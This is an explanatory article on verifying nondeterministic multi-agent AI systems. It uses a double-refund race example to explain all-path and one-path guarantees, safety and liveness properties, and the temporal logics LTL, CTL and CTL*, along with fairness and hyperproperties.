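# Verifying nondeterministic multi-agent and tool-using AI systems: all-path and one-path guarantees

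## How agents and tools produce many possible executions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions. The program carries out each action, gives the result back to the model and repeats until the task ends. Most actions call tools, which are ordinary software for tasks such as looking up an order, sending an email, editing a file or moving money. A multi-agent system has several agents doing related work, often at the same time. Conventional code called the orchestrator starts the agents, passes messages between them and carries out their tool calls.

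Verifying an agent system means establishing that it has a stated property, such as never refunding a customer twice. If a program always behaves the same way from the same starting state, one run shows whether the property holds from that state. Agent systems are seldom this predictable, because two runs of the same request can differ in which tools the agents call, in what order, and with what results. A claim that the system "works" may therefore mean that it works on every possible run or only on at least one.

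This difficulty predates AI agents. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) observed that concurrent processes can order their steps in so many ways that exhaustive testing is impossible, and that a program without a proof will probably have subtle errors that cause occasional, mysterious failures.

### One refund, two agents

Suppose a shop owes a customer one refund. The customer has written in twice, and two agents, A and B, pick up the case. They share one record of the order, whose status starts as "owed". Each agent reads the record and stops if the status is "refunded". Otherwise, it pays the customer and then writes "refunded" into the record.

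The procedure looks sound for either agent alone, since each checks before paying and leaves a note afterwards. Trouble starts when B reads the record after A has read it and before A has written to it:

| Step | What happens | Status of the record | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads "owed" | owed | 0 |
| 2 | B reads "owed" | owed | 0 |
| 3 | A pays | owed | 1 |
| 4 | A writes "refunded" | refunded | 1 |
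| 5 | B pays | refunded | 2 |
| 6 | B writes "refunded" | refunded | 2 |

At step 5, B acts on something that was true at step 2 and has been false since step 4.

An agent that pays takes three steps, always in the order read, pay, write. Choosing which three of the six places belong to A fixes the sequence, so there are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 complete executions. In 18 of them, both agents read before either writes, and the customer receives two payments. In the other two, which are the only correct ones, one agent finishes all its steps before the other reads. The late agent finds "refunded" and stops, so these executions have four steps instead of six. Adding a third agent with the same procedure raises the total to 1,428 executions, and the customer receives only one payment in 6 of them.

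These counts don't measure how likely each run is. If B usually starts a minute after A, nearly every run at the shop may be one of the two good ones.

The same pattern occurs wherever agents share data. *S-Bus* (2026) calls it a "structural race condition", in which two agents read the same version of a shared item and each prepares a change. One commits its change, and the other then commits without rereading the item. A common remedy is to refuse a write if the item has changed since the writer read it. In the refund example, this check would reject the second write, but only after both payments had gone out.

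### States, steps and executions

Computer scientists describe such a system as a transition system. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the standard definition, a tuple of six parts:

T = (S, Act, →, S₀, AP, L)

S is the set of states. A state is a snapshot of everything that affects what can happen next. For the refund, it consists of how far each agent has got, what it read, the status of the record and the number of payments so far. Act is the set of actions, such as "A pays". The arrow stands for the transitions, each of which links a state and an action to a resulting state. S₀ is the set of states in which the system may start. AP is the set of basic facts of interest, such as "paid twice", and L labels each state with the facts that are true in it.

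An execution, or path, is a maximal sequence of transitions from a starting state, meaning that it continues until no transition is available, or forever if the system never halts. A log that stops after A's payment records only part of an execution, and several complete executions begin with that same part.

The system is nondeterministic if some state allows more than one next step. In the starting state of the refund example, either agent may read first, and the model doesn't specify which one does or how likely each option is. A textbook chapter from TU Delft gives two reasons for modelling this way: sometimes nobody fully knows the details of a behaviour, and sometimes the details are too complex to write down. Both situations are common in agent systems. A company that rents a language model from a vendor cannot see how the vendor's servers handle its requests, and modelling every network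 delay would be too complex.

An agent's own loop has the same structure, though its states are far larger. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) represents an agent's state as its goal, conversation history, memory and retrieved documents, available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model produces output from that state, the program turns the output into an action, the world returns an observation, and the agent has a new state. With several agents, it also matters which agents can change which parts of the state. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency control for multi-agent systems, distinguishes environment state, which any agent can overwrite, from agent-local state, such as the text in a model's context window, which only that agent can change directly. The refund record is environment state, so when A changes it, the earlier "owed" reading in B's local context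 is not updated.

The possible executions in a model depend heavily on how finely it divides the steps. If reading, paying and writing formed one indivisible step, the refund system would have two executions, both correct. *Verification*, a lecture course by Finkbeiner, Faymonville and Gerke, shows the same effect in a protocol meant to let only one person at a time into a bank account. The account is safe if the protocol sets its two variables in a single step before entry, but if it sets them in separate steps, there is an ordering that lets two people in at once.

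### Where the branches come from

In the refund example, only timing causes the branching. Finkbeiner and colleagues model concurrent processes as if a scheduler chose which one runs at each moment, using a strategy unknown in advance. The resulting order of steps is called an interleaving. The order doesn't affect the outcome when the steps touch unrelated data. For example, adding 1 to x and subtracting 2 from y give the same result in either order. The order matters once agents share resources, as they often do in current products. *CoAgent* (2026) lists Claude Code's parallel sub-agents, the background agents of Codex and Cursor, and Kimi Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. Such agents read and write shared files, web pages and server configurations. In practice, the order of their steps depends on network delay, server load and how long each model takes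 to reply. If an agent reads a record and then waits for a model's reply before paying, another agent has plenty of time to act in between.

A second source is the language model's output. A model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally draws one at random using those probabilities. A different draw may only change the phrasing in a chat, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that in an agent, a few different tokens can turn a call that looks up an order into one that escalates the case to a human.

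In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) isolated the variation that comes from the agents themselves by giving them simulated tools that always return the same answer to the same call. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs, at the usual setting for random sampling. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools averaged 0.87 and the arguments passed to them averaged 0.69. About 60% of first divergences occurred within the first two steps. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures for current models will differ. Yagubyan also found that differences in arguments did not predict failure. That is plausible for search phrases and date formats, but it would be rash to assume the same for payments, where the amount is also an argument.

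A tool call can also have several outcomes, even when the agent's action is fixed. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, a framework that monitors agents as they run, gives the example of an agent that runs a test suite. The tests may pass, fail or time out, and each result leads to a different state. Databases can also change between calls, and services can go down. In the refund example, the payment service may move the money and then fail to reply. An agent that then retries pays the refund twice, even with no second agent involved. The count of 20 executions leaves out such failures because it covers only runs in which every call succeeds and no agent crashes midway.

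Users and attackers add the remaining branches. A user can repeat a request, change their mind or say something the designers didn't anticipate. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or email that an agent will later read (prompt injection), and Koohestani notes that these instructions may spread from one agent to the next. A transition system can represent all of this by letting the input take any possible value at each step, as the Aachen slides do for the input wires of a circuit. The model then covers hostile messages as well as polite ones, including those nobody has sent yet.

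### Why temperature zero still leaves variation

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model samples tokens. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software takes the token with the highest score. Even at zero, the same prompt often produces different text when the model runs on shared servers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

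This happens because computers round the numbers they store, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 if the machine works from left to right, and as 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the order of addition in its numerical routines depends on the size of the batch, which varies with traffic. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the output then continues from a different token. No random numbers are involved. The server would return the same answers if it were given exactly the same set of requests, but a single user neither sees nor controls the other requests. For that user, the variation is nondeterminism of the kind the Delft chapter describes, a detail left open because it is unknown.

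Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the system. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case in which one request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic serving has largely stayed within debugging and verification. Faster methods are emerging. *CoRun* (2026), published in August, achieved 15–324% more throughput than the earlier technique by controlling the shapes of the computations instead of replacing the routines. As of November, however, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still described variation at temperature zero as occurring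 in production as well as offline.

Small differences like these grow inside an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software repair tasks. One agent ran through the whole set ten times at temperature zero and solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks each time. Some of that spread may come from the tools and the test environment, because the experiment did not separate their effects from the model's.

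The refund problem would remain even if the model were perfectly repeatable. The 20 executions differ only in the order of the agents' steps. In each one, both agents follow their instructions exactly, and agents that read the same status make the same decision.

### Safety, liveness and the two guarantees

In a 1977 paper, Lamport divided the desired properties of a concurrent program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. He later described them as what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do.

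Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state for ever if the program halts, and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside it goes wrong at an identifiable point:

if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. "The customer never receives more than one payment" is of this type. Once the second payment has gone out, no continuation can make the execution satisfy the property. P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever hopeless:

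for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β with αβ ∈ P.

"The customer eventually receives a payment" is a liveness property, because however long the customer has waited, the money could still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "paid exactly once" combines the safety property "paid at most once" with the liveness property "paid at least once". A specification needs both, because agents that never pay anyone satisfy the safety property. In the refund example, all 20 executions satisfy the liveness property, but only 2 satisfy the safety property.

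Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, a program has a property when all of its executions lie in the set P, which is the all-path guarantee. The one-path guarantee requires only that at least one execution lies in P. The two guarantees are equivalent for a deterministic program with a single starting state, because it has only one execution. Ștefănescu, Ciobâcă and colleagues developed the proof method in *All-Path Reachability Logic* (2019) because an earlier method proved only one-path results, which are enough for deterministic languages but too weak for concurrent ones. In their example, two threads each add 1 to a shared number x. Every execution that finishes raises x by 1 or 2, but only some raise it by 2, because both threads may read the old value before either stores the new one, just as both agents may read "owed".

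Suppose the shop's engineers demonstrate their system, and the customer receives one payment. This proves the one-path claim that the system can handle the refund correctly. It shows only that this execution does not refute the all-path claim, because the other 18 executions are still possible. One-path claims are still useful. They show that a goal is reachable, and every reproducible bug proves that some execution goes wrong.

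A single trace can prove that some execution has a property, and a trace with two payments refutes the claim that every execution pays at most once. An all-path liveness claim, such as "every execution eventually pays", is harder to refute because an unfinished run might still pay. The trace must contain no payment and must either have ended or have entered a loop that can repeat forever. Traces that satisfy an all-path claim prove it only if they cover every execution. Koohestani concedes this limit for AgentGuard, since watching a system run cannot prove anything about paths it did not take. Establishing that a property holds for every execution requires a proof from the program's rules, an exhaustive search of a finite model, or a mechanism that prevents bad executions, such as a payment service that refuses a second refund on the same order.

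## What temporal logics say about all executions and about some execution

A proof or a search needs an exact claim, and ordinary English is often ambiguous. "The agent can always reply to the customer" might mean that every run contains a reply, that some run contains one, or that a reply remains possible at every point in every run. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Temporal logics are notations that distinguish them. They add operators for time to "and", "or" and "not", and some also add operators that specify whether a claim is about all executions or at least one.

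### LTL describes one execution

Linear temporal logic (LTL) came into computer science in 1977 through the work of Amir Pnueli. Its formulas start from the basic facts that label the states of a transition system:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is a basic fact, X means "next" and U means "until". Take an execution π = s₀, s₁, s₂, … and write πⁱ for the part of it that starts at sᵢ. "Not" and "and" have their usual meanings, and the rest work as follows:

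- π satisfies p if p is true in s₀.
- π satisfies X φ if π¹ satisfies φ.
- π satisfies φ U ψ if some πⁱ satisfies ψ and every πʲ with j < i satisfies φ.

F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. An execution that ends counts as repeating its last state forever, as in Alpern and Schneider's definition. For the refund, the safety property is G(payments ≤ 1) and the liveness property is F(payments ≥ 1).

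None of these operators refers to other executions. The all-path guarantee comes from the rule that a whole system satisfies a formula only if every one of its executions does. *Modalities for Model Checking* (Emerson and Lei, 1985) describes this convention as an implicit universal quantification over all possible futures.

Because a system satisfies an LTL formula only if all its executions do, it can fail both a formula and its negation. The refund system fails G(payments ≤ 1), since 18 of its 20 executions pay twice, and it also fails F(payments > 1), since the other two pay once. The same convention lets LTL tools answer simple one-path questions. To find out whether some execution satisfies φ, an engineer uses the tool to check whether all executions satisfy ¬φ. Any counterexample is an execution that satisfies φ.

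### CTL adds "on all paths" and "on some path"

Another approach is to describe the whole tree of possible futures. Saul Kripke, then a high-school student, suggested this to the logician Arthur Prior in a 1958 letter, which Vardi quotes in his 2025 lecture *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*. Kripke wrote that if the present has several possible next moments, and each of those has several more, the possible futures form a tree rather than a line.

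Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a path quantifier directly in front of every temporal operator. A means "on all paths from the current state", and E means "on some path from the current state". Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, build the logic from AX, EX, A[f U g] and E[f U g] and derive four more forms:

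- AG p: p is true in every state on every path.
- AF p: every path reaches a state where p is true.
- EF p: some path reaches a state where p is true.
- EG p: some path has p true in all its states.

Formulas can nest. AG EF p means that from every state the system can get into, some path leads to p. In the refund system, where "finished" means that both agents have stopped, the verdicts are:

| Formula | Verdict | Reason |
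|---|---|---|
| AG(payments ≤ 1) | false | 18 executions pay twice |
| EF(finished and payments = 1) | true | 2 executions end this way |
| AF(payments ≥ 1) | true | the first agent to read finds "owed" and goes on to pay |
| AG EF(finished) | true | from any state, the agents can carry out their remaining steps |
| AG EF(finished and payments = 1) | false | once both agents have read "owed", two payments will follow |

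The false AG EF formula reveals the mistake at an earlier step than the safety property does. In the bad run tabulated in the previous section, the second payment goes out at step 5, but the correct ending is already unreachable at step 2, before any money has moved.

AG EF(finished) holds here because all 20 executions finish. Suppose the shop fixes the race with a lock, which an agent must take before reading the record and release after writing to it. Then no execution contains a double payment. But if an agent crashes while holding the lock, the other agent waits forever. When such a crash is possible, EF(finished) still holds because the agents can finish without crashing, but AG EF(finished) fails because no path leads from the crashed state to a finish.

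A and E are duals, in the same way as "all" and "some" in ordinary logic:

¬AG p = EF ¬p  ¬AF p = EG ¬p  ¬EF p = AG ¬p

A single path can refute an all-path claim, as the trace with two payments did earlier. Clarke and colleagues built a model checker, a program that automatically decides whether a formula holds in a finite model. When a formula AG f was false, the program helped with debugging by printing a path to a state where f failed. Refuting a one-path claim is harder because it requires an argument about every path. Refuting a nested formula can require both. To refute AG EF(finished and payments = 1), an engineer needs a path to the state where both agents have read "owed", and then a proof that every continuation from there includes two payments, which a log of a single run cannot provide.

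CTL permits only one temporal operator after each quantifier. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, lifted this restriction by defining CTL*, in which A or E can stand before any linear-time formula. The grammar has two levels:

state formulas: f ::= p | ¬f | f ∧ f | E φ
path formulas: φ ::= f | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A φ abbreviates ¬E ¬φ. Every LTL requirement φ becomes the CTL* formula A φ, and every CTL formula is already a CTL* formula.

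### Requirements that LTL or CTL cannot express

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF p. The proof uses the fact that if every execution in a set satisfies an LTL formula φ, then every execution in any subset does too. Removing executions from a system therefore cannot make it violate an LTL requirement.

Removing executions from a system can make AG EF p false. Suppose a system starts in state s, where p is false, and can either stay there or move to state t, where p is true and the system stays forever. Some path leads to p from either state, so AG EF p holds. If we delete the step from s to t, the only remaining execution is s, s, s, …, which was already possible in the first system. The system can no longer reach p, so AG EF p fails. No LTL formula can be equivalent to AG EF p, because an LTL formula that holds for every execution of the first system must also hold for the second, whose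 executions are a subset of the first's. Lamport (1980) proved the result in essentially this way in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*.

Checking the negation doesn't help either. The negation of AG EF p is EF AG ¬p, which means that the system can reach a state from which p can never hold, now or later. Deleting the executions that lead to such states makes EF AG ¬p false, so no LTL formula can express it.

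This affects anyone who restricts a system after verifying it. If the shop decides that only agent A may handle refunds, its LTL guarantees remain valid as long as the remaining executions were all possible before. Any guarantee that relies on the quantifier E needs to be checked again. Halting a run midway, however, creates a new execution that ends where the original continued, and "The customer eventually receives a payment" can fail on it.

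CTL has a gap of its own. The LTL formula FG p means that on every execution p eventually becomes true and stays true. AF AG p looks like a translation, but it is stronger. Consider a single agent with three states:

- w: the agent waits, nothing has gone out, and the record says "owed".
- u: the agent has paid, but the record still says "owed".
- d: the record says "refunded", and the work is over.

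The agent may wait in w forever or move to u. From u it must move to d, where it stays. Let p be "the record agrees with the payments", which is true in w and d and false in u. FG p holds on every path, because p stays true if the agent never pays, and if it does pay, p becomes permanently true again at the next step. AF AG p fails because of the path that waits forever. At every state on that path the agent could still pay and make p false, so the path never reaches a state from which p stays true on all continuations.

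This example rules out only one candidate formula. To rule out the others, Lamport compared a model in which every execution ends with p true forever to one in which p merely keeps recurring. FG p holds only in the first. Lamport's branching-time logic had "always" and "eventually" on all paths but no "next" or "until". Every formula in it has the same truth value in both models, because in both any state can follow any other. Full CTL cannot express FG p on all paths either. CTL* can express both requirements, as A(FG p) and AG EF p.

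### Fairness

The gap at FG p has practical consequences because of fairness assumptions. Suppose the payment service sometimes replies "busy" without moving any money, and the agent tries again. The model now contains an execution in which the service is busy forever, so AF(payments ≥ 1) fails. A shop might reasonably regard that execution as unrealistic and want a guarantee about the others. In LTL, the assumption can go into the formula:

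(GF tried → GF accepted) → F(payments ≥ 1)

GF means "infinitely often", so the formula covers only executions in which a service that receives infinitely many attempts accepts some of them. CTL cannot express this condition, so Clarke and colleagues redefined the quantifiers A and E to range only over fair paths.

They distinguish three kinds of fairness. Impartiality requires every process to move infinitely often, so it is unsuitable for agents that finish and stop. Justice requires this only of a process that, from some point on, is always able to move, so a finished agent meets it. The strongest kind, which they call fairness, requires any process that is able to move infinitely often to do so infinitely often. The last two differ when agents compete for a lock. If A keeps taking and releasing the lock, B is able to move each time the lock is free but not while A holds it, so justice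 allows B to wait forever, while the strongest kind requires B to move eventually.

Their main example was the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable channel and repeats each one until an acknowledgement arrives. Each message carries a control bit so that the receiver can recognise duplicates, much as a payment service might use an order number to recognise a repeated refund. The model had 251 states. Three formulas required sending and receiving to alternate and each message to arrive with the right content. All three were false at first because the channel could lose the same message forever, but they became true under fairness constraints.

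The result depended heavily on those constraints. In the recorded session, one of them required the sender to be ready infinitely often to send a new message, which happens only after the previous message has been acknowledged. The constraint therefore assumed that messages keep getting through, and the checker established that they do so in the right order and with the right content. A liveness result for agents that retry failed tool calls should be checked for similar assumptions, especially if an attacker could keep the service busy.

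Fairness doesn't rescue the refund system's safety property, since nothing the scheduler does later can undo a second payment.

### Runs that end

Agent runs usually end, and their logs are finite. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) uses the same operators as LTL but evaluates them only up to the last recorded state. F p requires p to occur by the last state. X p is false in the last state because no next state exists. If the last state were instead treated as repeating forever, X p would have the same value there as p.

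Some distinctions between LTL formulas disappear on finite traces. For example, FG p and GF p both mean that p is true in the last state. A requirement such as "the agent keeps checking for new messages", which LTL would express with GF, therefore has to be stated differently, for example with a deadline.

LTLf suits completed runs. On the log of a run still in progress, F(payments ≥ 1) is false if no payment has been logged yet, even though one may arrive a minute later. Checking a single finite log takes time proportional to the length of the log times the length of the formula, and the result applies only to that run.

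### What checking costs

The time needed to check a whole model depends on the logic. The CTL algorithm of Clarke and colleagues labels each state with the parts of the formula that are true there, starting with the smallest parts. It takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the total number of states and transitions. In their version with fairness constraints, the time is also proportional to the number of constraints.

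| Logic | Can express FG p on every execution | Can express AG EF p | Worst-case time for model size m and formula length n |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | no | yes | proportional to m × n |
| LTL | yes | no | m × 2^O(n) |
| CTL* | yes | yes | m × 2^O(n) |

Model checking for LTL and for CTL* is PSPACE-complete, meaning that both are among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Checking CTL* takes about as much computation as checking LTL because a checker can handle the path quantifiers one at a time, from the innermost outward, using an LTL algorithm for each.

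The exponential in the LTL bound is usually less of a problem than it looks, because it applies to the formula, which people write by hand and keep short. With a model of size one million and a formula of length 10, the CTL bound is about 10 million steps and the LTL bound about a billion, ignoring constant factors. The size of the model is normally the greater obstacle, since the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents. The search methods discussed later are meant to reduce that size.

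### Linear or branching time

These differences fed a dispute that ran for decades. Lamport traces *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'* to a Stanford seminar around 1978, where people kept misunderstanding Pnueli's logic. In everyday speech, "it doesn't always rain" means that the rain eventually stops, which is a claim about the one future that will happen. But when programmers say that a program doesn't always give the right answer, they mean that it might give a wrong one, so they are talking about all the futures that could happen.

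In the paper, Lamport matched each logic to a different kind of nondeterminism. A nondeterministic algorithm, in the theoretical sense, pursues all its options at once and succeeds if one of them does, so EF(success) is the right requirement and branching time the right logic. In a concurrent program, only one of the possible executions takes place. Lamport argued that linear time fits this case better, partly because it can express fairness and partly because it matches how people construct proofs. People often reason that a payment either eventually happens or never does, and that because the second option is impossible, it happens. The first step is always valid on a single execution but not on a tree. With the busy payment service, neither AF(paid) nor AG(not paid) holds at the start.

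Emerson and Halpern replied with CTL*, which removes the need to choose between linear-time and branching-time logic. Lamport had already rejected that solution, arguing that a logic should express a system's relevant properties and leave out the irrelevant ones.

The hardware industry set out to standardise a specification language in 2000. According to Vardi, this led to a fierce debate over linear and branching time, with four candidates that included IBM's branching-time proposal and Intel's linear-time one. The resulting standard, PSL, consists of LTL with regular expressions, clocks and resets, plus a branching-time extension. Vardi had worked on Intel's language, so he is not a neutral source, but he also cites a 2009 email in which Clarke, a co-inventor of CTL, no longer wanted to be considered a proponent of branching time.

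Linear time has a practical advantage for agent systems. Engineers can use the same LTL formula to check a model, test a log and monitor a live run, whereas they can evaluate AG EF p only on a model that includes the paths not taken.

*Proving Possibility Properties* (1998) gives a method for proving that something always remains possible. On his page for the paper, Lamport says that possibility is never a correctness requirement, since users need a system that never produces a wrong answer and eventually produces a right one, not one that merely might. He proves possibility as a sanity check on the model, which ought to allow events that the real system cannot prevent, such as a user pressing a key. If the refund model accidentally left out the customer's second message, AG(payments ≤ 1) would hold, but the shop would learn nothing from it. Trying to prove that a second message always remains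 possible would expose the mistake.

LTL cannot express AG EF p, but a proof about executions can still establish it. The prover adds a fairness assumption under which p recurs on every execution, then shows that every finite prefix of an original execution can be extended to one that satisfies the assumption. Every reachable state therefore has some continuation that leads to p.

Some requirements that sound like possibilities are ordinary safety properties. If a cancel button must work in every state, then "cancel is available" must always be true. The same paper makes this point about actions in general. AG EF is needed when reaching the cancellation may take several steps. Tool support for possibility properties is limited. Hillel Wayne, who writes the newsletter *Computer Things*, suspects a chicken-and-egg problem in which engineers don't get used to noticing these properties because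 their tools can't check them.

### Thirty properties for agent systems

These choices matter in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025), which models systems that use two common protocols. Agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and send each other work through Agent2Agent (A2A). In the paper's first model, a host agent divides a user's request into a graph of sub-tasks and delegates them. The second covers each sub-task from creation to completion, error or cancellation. The paper states 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for sub-tasks, but leaves checking them against real code to future work.

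Half of the 30 formulas have the form AG(request → AF response). The first, for example, is AG(Req → AF Resp), which means that on every path, every user request eventually receives a reply. Another 13 are AG formulas about ordering or permitted steps, such as the rule that a sub-task may start only when the sub-tasks it depends on are complete. The remaining two are EF formulas.

Both EF formulas are weaker than their descriptions. Property 15 is described as meaning that a reply from the host agent is "always possible", but its formula in the paper's second version, EF(Resp), requires only that a reply be reachable from the start. A host agent that can answer its first user and then permanently stop responding satisfies this formula. The description corresponds to AG EF(Resp), which requires that a reply be reachable from every reachable state. Property 16, on whether a task graph can be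 built, has the same mismatch.

If every state has a path to a new request, the first property implies the stronger version of property 15, because every path from that request leads to a reply. The stronger version is then mainly useful for testing the model, as Lamport proposed. If the model accidentally allows no requests, AG(Req → AF Resp) is trivially true, but AG EF(Resp) fails unless replies can occur without requests.

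Two of the response properties, which Allegrini and colleagues classify as fairness, require that every A2A call and every MCP call eventually receive a response. They have the form of liveness properties, and the host agent's code cannot guarantee them if the server may never respond. The designers must either assume that servers respond or count a timeout as a response, as the paper's explanation allows. Allegrini and colleagues also describe the MCP property as requiring that calls "eventually succeed", but an error message satisfies the formula too.

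The sub-task properties have similar problems. One requires that every sub-task being dispatched eventually be in progress, and another makes cancellation permanent, so the first fails if a user can cancel a sub-task during dispatch. Every sub-task is guaranteed to terminate only if the number of retries is limited. The formula for completion requires that whenever the state is "completed", the previous state was "in progress". Read literally, this becomes false one step later, when the sub-task is still completed and its previous state was "completed" too. To fix this, the model would need a variable that stores the last different state. A model checker would find such problems quickly, so it is worth running one on a specification before relying on it.

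None of the 30 properties would exclude the double refund. Each of the two customer messages is a request that receives a reply, and every tool call gets a response. The dependency rule would make agent B wait for agent A if the two refunds were linked sub-tasks in one graph, but two separate messages may well produce two separate graphs. The shop would have to add its own property, AG(payments ≤ 1), for each order.

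### Requirements that compare executions

All the formulas so far use conditions that a path satisfies or fails regardless of what happens on other paths. Some requirements cannot be expressed this way. Suppose an agent answering one customer has another customer's address in its context, and the address should not affect the reply. A single run cannot establish whether this requirement holds, because it does not show what the agent would have written if the address had been different.

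Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of executions, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it applies to the system's executions taken together. For a deterministic agent, the privacy requirement compares two runs at a time:

for all runs π and π′, if the public inputs are equal, then the outputs are equal.

CTL* cannot express a comparison between paths, because a second path quantifier replaces the current path instead of adding another. HyperLTL gives each path a name, so a formula can refer to several at once.

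Nondeterminism makes the two-run version too strict. A model that samples its words will phrase the same reply differently on two runs even if the address is the same, and the requirement then fails although nothing has leaked. The usual remedy is to ask for a matching run:

for all runs π and π′ with equal public inputs, there is a run π″ with the same public input, the secret of π′ and the output of π.

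Someone who sees the output then cannot rule out any value of the secret, because each value could have produced it. This version is harder to check than the two-run version, which a pair of runs can refute. To refute this one, an engineer must show that no matching run exists anywhere in the system. In the worst case, each switch between "for all" and "there is" also adds an exponential to the complexity of model checking.

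Like AG EF p, the requirement can fail when executions are removed. Suppose an agent answers "yes" or "no" at random, whatever the secret bit is. Both answers are possible with either secret, so the requirement holds. Now suppose the agent is made deterministic and answers "yes" when the bit is 1 and "no" when it is 0. Every remaining run was possible before, so removing the randomness preserves every LTL guarantee, but the answer now reveals the secret.

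For language models, the requirement can also be too weak. If the software samples from the model's full distribution, every token has a probability above zero, so almost any reply is possible with any address in the context. A matching run then exists even if the agent reveals the real address 99 times out of 100. A useful privacy requirement has to compare how likely each reply is under different addresses, so it must be written in a logic that can express probabilities.

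## Choosing the guarantee by who controls each choice

The quantifiers A and E treat all the choices in a system alike, but in an agent system different parties make those choices. The orchestrator decides which agent runs next, a vendor's model generates the text, a payment service replies or times out, and a stranger writes the web page that an agent reads.

If the designer makes a choice, one good option is enough, because the designer can take it. If an opponent or a scheduler with an unknown rule makes it, any option may occur, so every option has to be good. Most systems contain both kinds of choice. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) separate the internal choices of a system from the external choices of its environment. Besides the usual questions of whether a property holds on all executions or on some execution, they ask whether the system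 can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment chooses.

### Angelic and demonic choice

*Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2023) traces the earlier history of the two kinds of nondeterminism that Lamport matched to different logics. In 1967 Robert Floyd proposed programs that could choose a value and label each ending a success or a failure. To place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, such a program chooses a row for each queen and fails if two queens clash. Only the successful runs count, as if an angel had made every choice. Dijkstra's guarded commands of 1975 instead let a program carry out any of the commands that are possible at a given point, and the program is correct only if every selection gives the right result, as if a demon were choosing.

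Real computers have no angel to pick the right option, so Floyd showed how to turn these programs into ordinary ones that backtrack. They try an option, undo it if it fails, and try the next. Coding agents can get the same benefit. If an agent writes ten patches, each in its own copy of a project, and keeps one that passes the tests, only one patch needs to be good, even though nobody controls how the model samples its words. This works only if the tests separate good patches from bad ones and the failed attempts leave nothing behind. A refund fails the second condition because the shop can't take the payment back.

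### May and must testing

*Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) uses the same distinction in a theory of testing. A test is a process with some states marked as successes, and it runs in parallel with the process under test. The process under test *may* pass if some joint run reaches a success state, and *must* pass if every joint run does.

Apt and Olderog illustrate this with two vending machines. After taking a coin, the first offers both tea and coffee, so the customer chooses the drink. The second selects one drink internally and offers only that. A test inserts a coin and then requests coffee. The first machine must pass, but the second only may, because it gets stuck if it has selected tea. Both machines have the same two complete executions, coin then tea and coin then coffee, so a record of completed sales cannot distinguish them.

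A refund agent that loads either a card tool or a bank-transfer tool at random resembles the second machine. A customer who needs a bank transfer may get one but can't count on it. An evaluation that marks a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds shows only that the agent may pass.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Research on automated planning applies these ideas to actions with uncertain outcomes. A plan here is a rule that gives the next action for each state. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) defines three kinds. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal, and a strong plan is guaranteed to reach it. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. It may loop, but it can always still reach the goal, and it ends only there.

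The payment service from the fairness example may reply "busy". One plan is to retry until the payment goes through, and another is to give up after three busy replies.

| Kind of plan | CTL requirement | Retry without limit | Give up after three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | EF paid | yes | yes |
| Strong cyclic | AG EF paid | yes | no |
| Strong | AF paid | no | no |

A plan that retries without limit is not strong, because the service could be busy forever. A plan that gives up after the third busy reply is not even strong cyclic, because no path from that point leads to a payment. Most engineers would still rightly prefer a limit, so the goal should change to "paid or handed over". If the agent hands the case to a person after the third failure, the limited plan is strong for this goal, provided that every call returns or times out.

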